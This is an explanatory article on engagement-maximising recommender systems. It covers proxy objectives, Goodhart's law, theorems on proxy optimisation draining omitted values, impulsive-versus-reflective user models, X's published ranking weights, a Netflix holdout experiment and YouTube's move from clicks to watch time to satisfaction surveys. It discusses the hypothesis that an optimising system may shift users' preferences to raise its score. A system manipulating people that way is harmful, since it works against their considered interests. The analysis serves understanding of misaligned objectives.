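# Engagement-maximising objectives and how deployed systems come to capture attention

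## The example of a system told to maximise engagement

Engagement is what people measurably do on an online service, including what they click, how long they watch, what they like, comment on and share, and whether they come back. Large platforms use recommender systems to select and order the content each user sees, and they build these systems mostly around predictions of engagement. An engagement-maximising objective is a training or ranking target that rewards a system for raising engagement. Critics worry that such objectives lead to attention capture, where a service holds people for longer than they would choose on reflection, and that harm may follow.

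In the simplest version of the example, a company wants satisfied users but cannot measure satisfaction, at least not for every user and every video. It can count every click and minute watched, so it tells a system to maximise one of those instead. Some of what raises the count is good material that people are glad to have watched. Some of it is clickbait, quarrels and episodes that keep people up until two in the morning, and the count does not distinguish between the two kinds. The company therefore gets its minutes without knowing whether its users are better off.

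Clicks and minutes are a proxy here, a measurable substitute for what the company actually wants. The broader concept behind "satisfaction" is user welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes by their own considered judgement.

### Why alignment researchers like it

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people really want, have relied on this example for years. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, called content recommendation "perhaps the clearest demonstration" of harm from the mismatch between what designers can specify and what they want. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) called this mismatch in recommender systems the recommender alignment problem and treated it as a special case of the general alignment problem.

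The appeal of the engagement example is easiest to see by comparing it with the older paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligent machine that is told to make paperclips and turns everything within reach into them. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) recalled how popular the paperclip example was becoming when she began work on alignment in 2015. She also said that prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng dismiss the worry behind such examples as science fiction. When she needed an example of a harmful strategy that never appears in training, the best she could find was a pair of glasses that make the world look rosy, and she apologised to her audience for how sci-fi it sounded.

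The recommender is a real system, already in wide use. People spent about a billion hours a day on Facebook in 2017 and more than that on YouTube in 2019, according to figures Vendrov and Nixon collected in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*. They argued for working on recommenders partly because these systems share technical problems with far more capable AI, such as learning what people value from what they say and withstanding adversaries who try to game the system. They also argued that a researcher who changes a deployed recommender can find out fairly soon whether the change helped.

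But a system can exist without doing the harm that the example attributes to it. In October 2021, after a reader objected, Vendrov and Nixon added a note to their essay conceding that the evidence for concrete harms from recommenders was "quite weak and speculative". They had estimated that recommenders directly cause the loss of a million healthy years of life annually, assuming that time spent on current recommenders is 1% worse than it could be. Vendrov expressed very low confidence that the numbers meant anything. The example's great advantage over the paperclip maximiser is that real systems can be examined, so anyone who uses it should check whether those systems do the harm it describes.

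### Three claims in one example

The example bundles three claims, and it is common to see someone establish one of them and then help themselves to the others.

One claim is that engagement differs from welfare, and in a weak form this is hard to deny. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, point out that people reply to posts because they are angry, click on things to find out what they are, and watch addictive videos out of temptation. More recently, Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study which found that the main feed on X, formerly Twitter, wrongly treats outrage as interest. It is harder to say how big the gap is and how much engagement platforms would lose by closing it. Carvalho (2022), in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, trained recommenders in a toy simulated society and found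 that the engagement maximisers were generally worse for it than aligned ones, "but not always". *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) models a recommender that repeatedly suggests items to a user, and finds that maximising engagement and maximising the user's benefit require different policies. Yet a policy that took the user's benefit into account came close to the best achievable benefit while giving up a minuscule amount of engagement. If real platforms resembled that model, companies could serve their users much better while losing little engagement. The model is deliberately simple, though, and real platforms may differ from it.

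Another claim is that stronger optimisation widens the gap between time spent and users' welfare. A crude system that slightly increases minutes of use might help both users and the company, while a very good one might find all the ways to increase minutes that don't help users. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure which tracks something well tends to stop tracking it once people target the measure. For example, clicks are decent evidence of interest until people start writing headlines to get them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain conditions, the damage from this kind of optimisation has no limit.

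The last claim is that the system may change the user to raise the score. A change in what a user wants that the system's own choices bring about is called a preference shift. People with narrow, predictable tastes may be easier to keep watching, so a system rewarded for viewing time over months could gain by making people that way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell is the best-known source of this argument. Supporting it requires evidence that users changed, that the change raised the score, and that the change happened because it raised the score. A study of X's feed by Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues, summarised in Nature Asia (2026), found that the algorithm shifted political attitudes and that the shift persisted after people went back to a chronological feed. This shows that users changed, but not that the change raised engagement or happened for that reason.

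One of these claims can be true without the others. Suppose a feed promotes angry posts because they get replies. Engagement and welfare then differ, but the feed may not make anyone angrier, and even if it does, the reason may not be that angrier people reply more. The documented cases are much more relevant to some of the claims than to others. Most evidence from deployed platforms concerns the gap between engagement and welfare. The evidence that optimisation widens this gap comes mainly from mathematical models, with some support from cases where a company changed its target and behaviour changed in response. The cleanest evidence of systems changing people to raise a score comes from simulations and laboratory experiments, where researchers set the reward themselves.

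### From millions of items to one feed

A platform with millions of items cannot examine each one carefully every time somebody opens the app. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes the usual solution, which has two stages. The first, candidate generation, is fast and rough. It cuts the full catalogue to a few hundred items, as Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. A slower model then ranks those items.

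X is a convenient example because it has published much of its code. In the version that X (2026) documented in May, some candidates are recent posts from accounts the user follows. To find the rest, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), a blogger's reading of the fuller code that X released in August, the system starts with a few thousand candidates, keeps 50 after scoring and shows the user 35.

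The ranking model does not estimate anything like quality or relevance. For each candidate it predicts how likely this user is to take each of a list of actions: like the post, reply to it, copy its link, block its author, report it. The ranking score is then a weighted sum,

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

with negative weights for actions such as blocking and reporting. The model learns the probabilities from data. People at the company set the weights.

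The calculation below illustrates the effect of the weights. It uses weights from X's August code and made-up probabilities for two imaginary posts.

| Action | Weight | Probability, holiday photo | Contribution | Probability, political jibe | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.200 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
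| Report | −234 | 0.0001 | −0.023 | 0.0002 | −0.047 |
| Score | | | 0.097 | | 0.193 |

The jibe scores twice as high, even though the user is less than half as likely to like it and twice as likely to report it, because replies count for ten times as much as likes. Someone at the company decided that replies were worth 5, which promoted jibes without anyone having to choose that outcome.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, so one report does not cancel 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), despite the popular claim. Rare actions need large weights to affect the score at all. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, gives the same forty-to-one ratio between copying a link and liking, but this confirms only what is in the published code. Commenters on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*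 objected that outsiders cannot check whether the live site runs that code.

X also adjusts the sum, for example by lowering the scores of repeated posts by one author and multiplying the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75. Despite these adjustments, the general design is typical. In *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Narayanan (2023) found that the code Twitter first released that year contained a standard engagement predictor of the sort most major platforms use.

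### Signals, trials and money

The predictions need data, and nearly all of it comes from users' behaviour. An implicit signal is a preference the system infers from what someone does, such as how long they linger on a video. A stated preference is one the user expresses directly, in a survey or by pressing a button marked "not interested". Platforms have far more implicit signals than stated preferences. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, skipping half of the videos, leaves a record of over half a million interactions.

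The abundant behavioural data may also be skewed. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that such data over-represent quick emotional reactions at the expense of considered choices, so a model trained on them learns what people react to. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) concludes that to learn what its users value over the long term, a platform has to collect something other than engagement data, and suggests surveys. Stated preferences have their own problems, since people may say they want documentaries but not watch them.

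Companies choose between versions of a recommender with A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users get a changed version and are compared with everyone else. Sometimes a company also withholds a change from a holdout group so that it can keep measuring the change's effect. These trials are the best evidence available on what a feed does to people, because random assignment rules out the explanation that unhappy people simply scroll more. They are also part of the optimisation. A ranking model that only predicts the next click isn't optimised for how it changes the user over the next year, but a company that runs trial after trial and keeps whichever version raises return visits is selecting for long-run effects, whether or not anyone understands them. "The system" in the example is therefore best read as the software and this process together.

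A company would keep the version with more minutes mainly because of advertising. A platform funded by advertising earns money when users see or click adverts, and users who stay longer and return more often see more of them. Satisfaction brings in revenue only to the extent that satisfied users stay and return. Engagement is therefore a proxy for both the user's welfare and the company's income, but it tracks income more closely. Narayanan stresses that engagement is also a practical target, because every post shown produces an immediate response that an algorithm can learn from, whereas no one has a good way to trace a single ranking decision to its effect on revenue or happiness a year later.

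### Ranking is not the whole app

Much of what people dislike about these services has little to do with ranking. Infinite scroll removes the bottom of the page. Autoplay starts the next video unless the user stops it. Notifications prompt people to return after they have put the phone down. Designers choose and build these interface features, and an app could have all of them with a strictly chronological feed.

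Platforms have hired hundreds of psychologists. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan argues that behavioural expertise goes into the design of interfaces, while the recommendation algorithms mostly look for patterns in behavioural data. The algorithms are not very accurate about individuals: on most platforms users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. Narayanan's explanation for why users put up with so many misses is that a good interface lets them skip a post with a flick of the thumb.

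People regularly treat evidence about one of these things as evidence about the other. A trial that replaces a ranked feed with a chronological one tests the ranking, but not the scrolling or the notifications. A trial that pays people to quit an app removes the ranking, the interface and contact with friends on the app at the same time, so it cannot show which of them caused the harm. A finding that phones impair concentration does not single out recommenders, because email is as plausible a cause.

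Ranking and interface also affect each other. Autoplay can keep videos running while the viewer is asleep or out of the room, and a ranking model trained on viewing time may count those minutes as interest.

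## Why maximising a proxy can leave users worse off

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model the world as a list of attributes, and the designer's utility rises with each one. The designer gives a machine a proxy utility that includes only some of these attributes, and the machine changes the world step by step to raise that proxy. A shared resource constraint limits the attributes' combined level, so the machine can't raise them all at once. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

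Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's worked example is a recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. To represent users' finite attention and the finite space on the screen, they cap the sum of the four values' squares at 100. The designer can measure revenue easily and quality with some effort, so the proxy includes only those two. It omits diversity and also well-being, which is extremely hard to measure.

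The table shows how such a system changes, starting from a chronological feed that scores high on diversity and well-being. The starting values are invented, and no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility | Utility without revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 15 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
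| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 7.1 |

Optimising the proxy raises utility at first. The chronological feed earns almost nothing, so giving up a little diversity adds a lot of revenue and quality. Beyond the midpoint, the same trade loses more utility than it gains, but the system keeps making it because the proxy is still rising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two of the four attributes they put in the proxy.

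Their utility goes to the designer, who wants the revenue. Users get none of it directly, so the last column leaves it out. By that measure, users gain nothing in the first half of the process and lose more than half of what they had in the second.

In general, if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its minimum. Suppose some diversity remained. The machine could reduce it slightly, which would loosen the constraint and leave room to increase revenue. That would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final. This happens even if nothing in the objective penalises diversity, because reducing any omitted attribute lets the machine increase the ones the proxy includes.

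Draining the omitted attributes might still raise utility overall if they matter little. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore prove a stronger result: under two conditions, optimisation eventually pushes utility below any given level, however low. The first condition is compactness, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum value. When compactness holds, it is usually because of diminishing returns. Each extra unit of revenue adds less to utility, relative to the resources it uses up, until it adds almost nothing. The result applies to any optimisation method that keeps pushing the proxy towards its maximum.

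### How much of the theorem survives

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is the wrong condition, and that it is wrong in two directions.

It is too weak because so much depends on the attributes' floors. Suppose the recommender in the table starts with all four attributes at 3, perhaps because the software is bad. Utility is then 12. Maximising the proxy still drives diversity and well-being to zero, but utility rises to 14.1, so the designer does better than by leaving the system alone. Users' utility, which excludes revenue, falls from 9 to 7.1. Compactness implies that the outcome would be terrible if the attributes could fall far enough, but not that they can.

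Compactness is also too strong a condition, because it excludes every utility function that has a limit to how bad things can get. If we squash a utility function that meets the condition into the range between 0 and 1, keeping all states in the same order, the machine behaves exactly as before and ruins the same things, but the theorem no longer applies.

Neth proposes a replacement condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted feature is above its floor today and that every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's. Together with the draining result, this implies that maximising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than at the start. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that the best achievable state keeps some omitted feature above its floor. Under that condition, maximising the proxy misses the best state but may still improve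 on the present one.

So the draining result still holds, even if utility does not rise with every attribute. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), the conference that published the paper, called that assumption unjustified. The objection is reasonable, since few people want endlessly more diversity in their feed. But Neth notes that the draining proof only needs the proxy to rise with the attributes it names. This matters for engagement because people hardly value viewing time in itself. At best it correlates with what they value, and the result covers such proxies too.

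The claim of unlimited harm is less well supported, because it depends on how low the things left out of the objective can fall, and nobody has measured that for any real feed. The remaining claim is that maximising engagement for long enough will harm users if losing one of those things entirely would leave them worse off, whatever they got in return. Social feeds seem to meet this condition easily, since few people would give up sleep entirely for any number of good videos.

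The qualification "for long enough" is important because, as Neth stresses, the results concern the long run and do not establish how quickly the effects appear. The model also does not allow for companies changing their objectives or users leaving. The theorem therefore cannot show whether a given feed is on the rising or the falling part of the curve.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse changing the objective as one remedy. They prove that utility keeps improving if the proxy always includes the attributes that matter most at the moment, the machine wastes nothing, and it moves slowly enough for people to revise the proxy in time. They also prove that a machine does no damage if it holds all the omitted attributes constant. Neth replies that both remedies require measuring or controlling the things that the designer left out because they were hard to measure. Neth more modestly suggests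 stopping when things are visibly getting worse, though this still requires someone to notice and to work out that the optimisation is the cause.

Newer models lead to similar conclusions in other ways. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study agents that pass an idealised form of alignment training and identify when optimisation can still drive human value below a catastrophic threshold in the limit. They favour designs that limit optimisation pressure, such as quantilizers, which choose at random among the better options instead of always taking the best. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a proxy that gives a small reward for reaching a stepping stone to the goal. In its example, the stepping stone gives only a twentieth of the goal's reward, but reaching the goal commits the agent to a very long spell elsewhere,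 so staying on the stepping stone gives more reward on average. Time on a site is similarly a stepping stone to satisfied customers.

### Users who keep going against their own judgement

These models leave out the person holding the phone. If a feed makes people worse off, why don't they put it down?

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how a platform can leave users worse off even when its only goal is to make them happy. The platform in their model goes wrong because it infers what people want from what they do. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine, but the guest may have been hoping that the host would take the chips away.

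Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as having two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. If the item on the screen appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to continue. The reflective self bears the consequences, including the loss of time the user could have spent on something else, and the model treats its utility as the user's welfare. Kleinberg and colleagues call the probability that the impulsive self takes over "moreishness", and they cite experiments documenting self-control problems with social media. The user's tastes stay fixed in the model, so the harm doesn't depend on a change in preferences.

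In a simplified version of the model, only the impulsive self decides whether to continue, and the probability of continuing is the same after every item. The user then views an average of 1 / (1 − probability of continuing) items.

| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Value per item | 3 | 1 |
| Probability of continuing | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Average items viewed | 2 | 10 |
| Cost of time per item | 1.5 | 1.5 |
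| Net value per item | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Net value per session | +3 | −5 |

A company that ran an A/B test on items viewed would choose B, because its users view five times as many items as A's. B also delivers more total value, 10 against 6, if the users' time is ignored. B's users are still worse off because each item is worth less to them than what they would otherwise do with the time.

The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how much the user's time is worth. If the time spent on an item is worth less than 0.5 to the user, B is better for them than A, and maximising engagement selects the right feed. This may be true for someone stuck on a delayed train. Between 0.5 and 1, B is still worth watching but A is better, and above 1, B harms the user. Click logs don't record the value of the user's time, which varies between people and with the time of day.

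Raising the quality of B's items can also reverse the result. With the cost of time back at 1.5, B is better for the user than A once each of B's items is worth more than 1.8. Lowering B's continuation probability to 0.5 only reduces the user's loss from 5 to 1. If A's continuation probability rose above 0.9, A would produce more engagement as well as more welfare, so the two objectives would no longer conflict.

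In the full model, however, the reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and it foresees how the session will go. A user who expects to lose 5 never opens Feed B, so B gets no engagement. B wins on engagement only if users misjudge the session or arrive without having chosen to, for example through a video that a friend has embedded elsewhere.

But a platform doesn't have to serve B neat. It can mix the two feeds at random, and then the numbers look like this.

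| Share of items from B | Average items viewed | Net value per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | +3 |
| 25% | 2.5 | +2.5 |
| 50% | 3.3 | +1.7 |
| 75% | 5 | 0 |
| 100% | 10, if anyone opens it | −5 |

Engagement rises as the platform adds more of B, up to 75%, where the user gains nothing from the session and is indifferent about opening the app. If the platform adds any more, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove the same result for a platform that can vary only how moreish its content is. The setting that maximises session length leaves the user with exactly zero utility. The company would find this baffling, because its engagement metrics would improve with every change until the user went "cold turkey" and deleted the account.

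### When longer sessions are good news

The full model allows for the possibility that people watch for a long time because they are enjoying themselves. Let v be the average value of an item, W the cost of the time it takes, q the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants more, and p the moreishness. Once the reflective self has had enough, further items bring no value but still cost W. This gives

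expected utility = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

expected session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

provided that the utility is not negative, since otherwise the user stays away. Interest and moreishness both lengthen the session, but moreishness only ever subtracts from utility. Take items worth 3 with a time cost of 1.5. If q is 2/3 and p is zero, the average session lasts three items and the user gains 4.5. If q and p are both 1/2, the average session also lasts three items, but the user gains only 1.5. The average session length cannot tell a company which of these it has produced.

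Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the content that maximises engagement can differ from the content that is best for users in only two ways. It may be more moreish (harder to stop consuming), or it may hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. Watching the long series involves no weakness of will, so even a perfectly disciplined user can be worse off with an engagement-maximising feed.

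However, if none of the content is very moreish and all of it is worth about the same, maximising engagement provably gives users nearly the best utility available.

Surveys and user behaviour can help show which kind of content a platform has. Even a small number of surveys can show whether satisfaction falls as sessions get longer. If fewer people visit but those who do stay longer, this suggests that the content is like chips, which people keep eating on impulse. A break reminder that prompts many people to leave the app immediately suggests the same, because the break gives them a chance to reflect and act on their considered preferences.

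There is reason to suspect that real feeds favour content people consume on impulse. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* argues that behavioural data over-represent impulsive reactions, and that these are easier to predict than considered ones, especially when people have too much to look at. The argument is conceptual and doesn't establish how strongly feeds favour such content. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) builds a related model in which each item has some "enrichment" and some "temptation", both of which vary from user to user. In this model, the conflict between the two affects which item people choose as well as how long they stay, so a feed could serve its users badly even if they all stopped when they meant to.

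### What it takes to steer the feed

A user who understood this might try to train the algorithm by refusing the tempting items. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out how far ahead such a user has to look for this to work.

In Shirali's model, the reflective self decides whether to engage with an item, and the impulsive self decides for how long. Tempting items hold everyone longer. Some users find a second kind of item more rewarding, while others really do prefer the tempting kind. The algorithm maximises engagement and infers which type of user it is serving from what that user accepts and refuses. If a tempting item holds someone twice as long as a rewarding one, that person has to refuse it more than half the time before offering the rewarding one instead would increase engagement. Each refusal means giving up the tempting item's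 value now for a benefit that comes only later.

When other people's tastes pull the algorithm strongly towards the tempting items, refusing is worthwhile only for users whose planning horizon, in steps, exceeds

value of rewarding item / (value of rewarding item − value of tempting item)

When the two items have values of 3 and 1, users need to look one and a half steps ahead, which almost anyone could manage. When the values are 3 and 2.7, they need to look ten steps ahead. Users who don't look that far ahead take whatever is on offer, and the algorithm ends up steering them. Users have to look furthest ahead when the two items are nearly equal in value, which is also when they gain the least per item from steering the algorithm.

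Giving users a slightly inconvenient way to show disinterest, such as clicking a button, shortens the required horizon. If the click is a nuisance worth 0.15, the values are 3 and 2.7, and the tempting item holds people twice as long, the horizon falls from ten steps to six. The click lets people reveal what they want while giving up less of what is in front of them. Shirali assumes that users know what is good for them and that the algorithm knows their strategies. Both assumptions are generous, especially the first when applied to people who keep watching things they regret.

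Users can also act together to change what a system promotes. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models groups who deliberately give high ratings to content they want promoted. If the platform's utility is total engagement, an effective campaign raises it, because the extra ratings count as engagement. The platform then has no reason to resist, but users are correcting the feed by adding to the engagement it was already maximising.

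*CLEAR* (2026) reports on deployed controls that let Instagram users state their interests directly. The system scored 79.6% on a measure of responsiveness to newly declared interests, and 87.2% of a sample of the resulting recommendations were independently judged to be on topic. Removing unwanted interests is harder. When a method that also demotes similar content was added to the existing filter, suppressed interests were 24% less likely to reappear after 28 days than with the filter alone, so about three quarters of the reappearances remained. These figures measure how well the feed follows users' requests, and it can follow impulsive requests as readily as considered ones.

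### The case that engagement tracks value

The best recent evidence for the defence comes from Netflix. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment on 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days between February and April 2025. A holdout group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the rest received each improvement as Netflix released it.

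Subscribers with the updated system watched 0.37% more hours, played 1.2% more distinct titles and played something on 0.21% more days. They also completed 1.3% more titles and gave 0.57% more positive thumbs ratings. These increases are small, but they come from only two months of routine engineering on a mature system.

The cause of the gain matters more than its size. Recommenders tend to recommend hits when they have little data about a person's taste. The updated system shifted recommendations from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, and people watched more. Aridor and colleagues interpret this as better matching, in which some subscribers were recommended titles they wanted to watch instead of blockbusters they didn't. If they are right, engagement rose because the recommendations improved, which is how engagement maximisation is supposed to work.

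The rise in days with a play also counts in Netflix's favour. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so people should open it less often if sessions increasingly hold their attention without giving them much they value. The evidence is imperfect because a day counts only if the subscriber plays something, so some of the increase may come from visits that would otherwise have ended without a play.

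The quality measures are weaker than they sound. Depending on the version of the measure, a title counted as complete once someone had watched 15, 30 or 45 minutes of it on the first day, or all of it if it was shorter. Netflix's recommender optimises for thumbs, among other signals, so a rise in thumbs partly reflects that optimisation. The average title did not get better, since the share of plays that reached 30 minutes and the share that earned a positive thumb both fell slightly, and most of the other averages stayed flat. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the additional plays were marginal titles that people would otherwise have skipped, and they could not establish whether the substituted titles were better or worse than the ones they replaced.

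All the researchers worked at Netflix during the project. A more important limitation is that their model assumes people play a recommended title only if they prefer it to doing something else. Kleinberg and colleagues reject this assumption, and without it an extra hour of viewing could be a gain or a loss. Netflix is also a favourable case for engagement because it charges a subscription, and deciding whether to keep paying lets people act on their reflective preferences in a way that a free feed doesn't. The experiment did not measure regret, lost sleep or what subscribers would otherwise have done with the time, and in the two-feed example the value of that time is enough to reverse the answer.

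## YouTube: from clicks to watch time to satisfaction surveys

YouTube has replaced its proxy several times and publicly explained most of the changes. In early 2011, its engineers trained the recommender to maximise clicks, and views surged. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, the team then noticed that users were moving from one video to the next instead of finishing them.

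Cristos Goodrow, who ran search and recommendations at the time, later described the problem in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). Someone looking for Wimbledon highlights clicks on a promising thumbnail and gets a fan in a bedroom talking about the match. The next recommendation is another video of the same kind. Each of these videos counts as a view, so someone who clicks on five of them before finding the highlights generates six views, while someone who finds the highlights immediately generates one.

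### A billion hours a day

In March 2012 YouTube announced, in *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*, that watch time would become the leading signal for recommendations, although clicks would still count. In August, *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time* mocked what the old system had rewarded ("Cleavage thumbnails, anyone?"), and in October YouTube began ranking search results by watch time too. Views immediately fell by 20%, according to Goodrow, while total watch time rose.

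In the August post, YouTube also explained that it chose the new proxy because it took more viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found. Kleinberg and colleagues reject this inference. The only evidence YouTube gave for it in the post was that viewing time had gone up, which is what the engineers had built the system to achieve.

Some video makers quickly shortened their videos to raise the share that viewers finished, while others lengthened them to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that they had misunderstood, because the system was optimising for how much a video lengthened a viewing session, including the videos watched after it. The switch from clicks to watch time therefore removed the reward for misleading thumbnails but gave video makers a new incentive to keep people on the site.

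Late in 2012, YouTube set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, according to the investor John Doerr's *Measure What Matters* (2018). People were then watching about 4 billion hours a month, or roughly 130 million a day, so the target required more than sevenfold growth in four years. Viewing time later passed 500 million hours a day and was growing by 50% a year, according to a Business Insider article reproduced on VideoNuze. YouTube reached the target in 2016.

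Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube used metrics such as watch time to guide most business and technical decisions, including how it paid its staff. This gave the people who tuned the recommender a financial incentive to increase viewing hours.

### How the 2016 ranker estimated watch time

The ranking model that Covington and Adams described in 2016 predicts how long a user will watch a video if YouTube shows it to them. It uses logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the odds of a yes-or-no event, in this case a click. Each training example is an impression, meaning one occasion when a user saw a video's thumbnail. An impression without a click counts once, while an impression with a click counts once for every unit of time, say a second, that the user watched.

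To see why this produces watch time, take N impressions that look the same to the model. Suppose that k of them led to a click and that the viewers watched for times T₁ to Tₖ. The model has to give all of them one probability, q, and training picks the q that minimises the weighted error

loss = −(ΣTᵢ) log q − (N − k) log(1 − q)

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

ΣTᵢ / q = (N − k) / (1 − q)

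and therefore

odds = q / (1 − q) = ΣTᵢ / (N − k)

Now divide the top and bottom by N, and write P for the click rate k/N:

odds = (ΣTᵢ / N) / (1 − P)

The numerator is the expected watch time, which is the average per impression with unclicked impressions counted as zero. When few impressions lead to clicks, 1 − P is close to 1, so the odds nearly equal the expected watch time. With 1,000 impressions and 20 clicks of 300 seconds each, the expected watch time is 6 seconds per impression and the odds are 6,000/980, or about 6.1.

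A logistic regression normally converts its output, the logarithm of the odds, into a probability. When serving recommendations, YouTube's ranker instead exponentiates that output and uses the result as the score.

The approximation fails when clicks are common. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* tests it on simulated data. The estimate matched the true average almost exactly at a click rate of one in a thousand, but at a click rate of one half it was 12.6 against a true figure of 6.3. Dividing by 1 − P also keeps a little of the old reward for clicks. If two videos have equal expected watch time but click rates of 5% and 1%, the one with the higher click rate scores about 4% higher.

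A bigger problem, which *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025) notes, is that the method works poorly when videos differ greatly in length. If people are equally likely to click on either video, a forty-minute documentary that they abandon after ten minutes outranks a three-minute repair guide that solves their problem.

### Asking viewers what they thought

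As an example of bad watch time, Goodrow admits to having stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking. To separate such viewing from the rest, YouTube asks a sample of viewers to give a video they watched one to five stars. Only videos with four or five stars count towards what the company calls "valued watchtime". According to Fortune, YouTube shifted its focus towards satisfaction in 2016, though in April 2019 it had still not decided how a related measure, "quality watch time", would work.

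The table compares the three proxies on three imaginary videos, using made-up inputs. The last column multiplies expected minutes by the share of viewing rated four or five stars.

| Video | Chance of a click | Minutes if clicked | Expected minutes | Share rated 4–5 stars | Expected valued minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading thumbnail | 10% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 20% | 0.01 |
| Match highlights | 4% | 6 | 0.24 | 80% | 0.19 |
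| Late-night marathon | 1% | 40 | 0.40 | 40% | 0.16 |

A system that maximises clicks promotes the misleading thumbnail. Watch time promotes the marathon, and valued watch time promotes the highlights.

Most people never fill in the survey, so YouTube trained a model to predict what everyone would have answered. The company holds back some real responses to check the predictions. This is a sensible test, but the held-back answers also come from people who answer surveys, so it cannot show whether the model is right about those who don't. Viewers also rate each video separately, so the ratings can miss regret about the total time spent watching. Someone can honestly give four stars to each of six videos and still regret having watched all six.

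Surveys also cannot detect falsehood. Goodrow concedes that a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube responded with another fix. Human evaluators judge the quality of videos, and a model trained on their judgements can override the engagement and satisfaction signals.

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranker that handles several objectives at once. The paper identifies the underlying difficulty, which is that implicit feedback doesn't always match what users get out of a video. The model takes a few hundred candidate videos and predicts both engagement behaviours, such as clicks and time spent, and satisfaction behaviours, such as likes, dismissals and ratings, for each one.

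These objectives can conflict, and training one shared network on all of them may make it worse at each. The model therefore contains several sub-networks, called experts, and learns a separate weighting of them for each objective. Another small network estimates how much of a click is due to the video's position on the page, since people are more likely to click on videos near the top. Without that correction, the ranker would be trained to treat clicks caused by its own past placements as evidence of what users like.

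The final score multiplies the weighted predictions, whereas X's ranker adds them. Multiplying makes a very low prediction on one objective hard to offset with a high one on another, so a video that people would watch for an hour and then dislike should rank lower than it would if the predictions were added. As at X, employees set the weights by hand, aiming for the best combined performance on engagement and satisfaction.

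### Planning over a session

A ranker that predicts only the response to one video doesn't account for what the viewer watches next. Suppose a viewer would watch video A for 10 minutes, then usually watch 2 minutes more and leave. The same viewer would watch video B for 6 minutes, then 12 minutes more. A ranker that maximises watch time on the next video would choose A, while one that maximises it over the session would choose B, because B leads to 18 minutes in total and A to 12.

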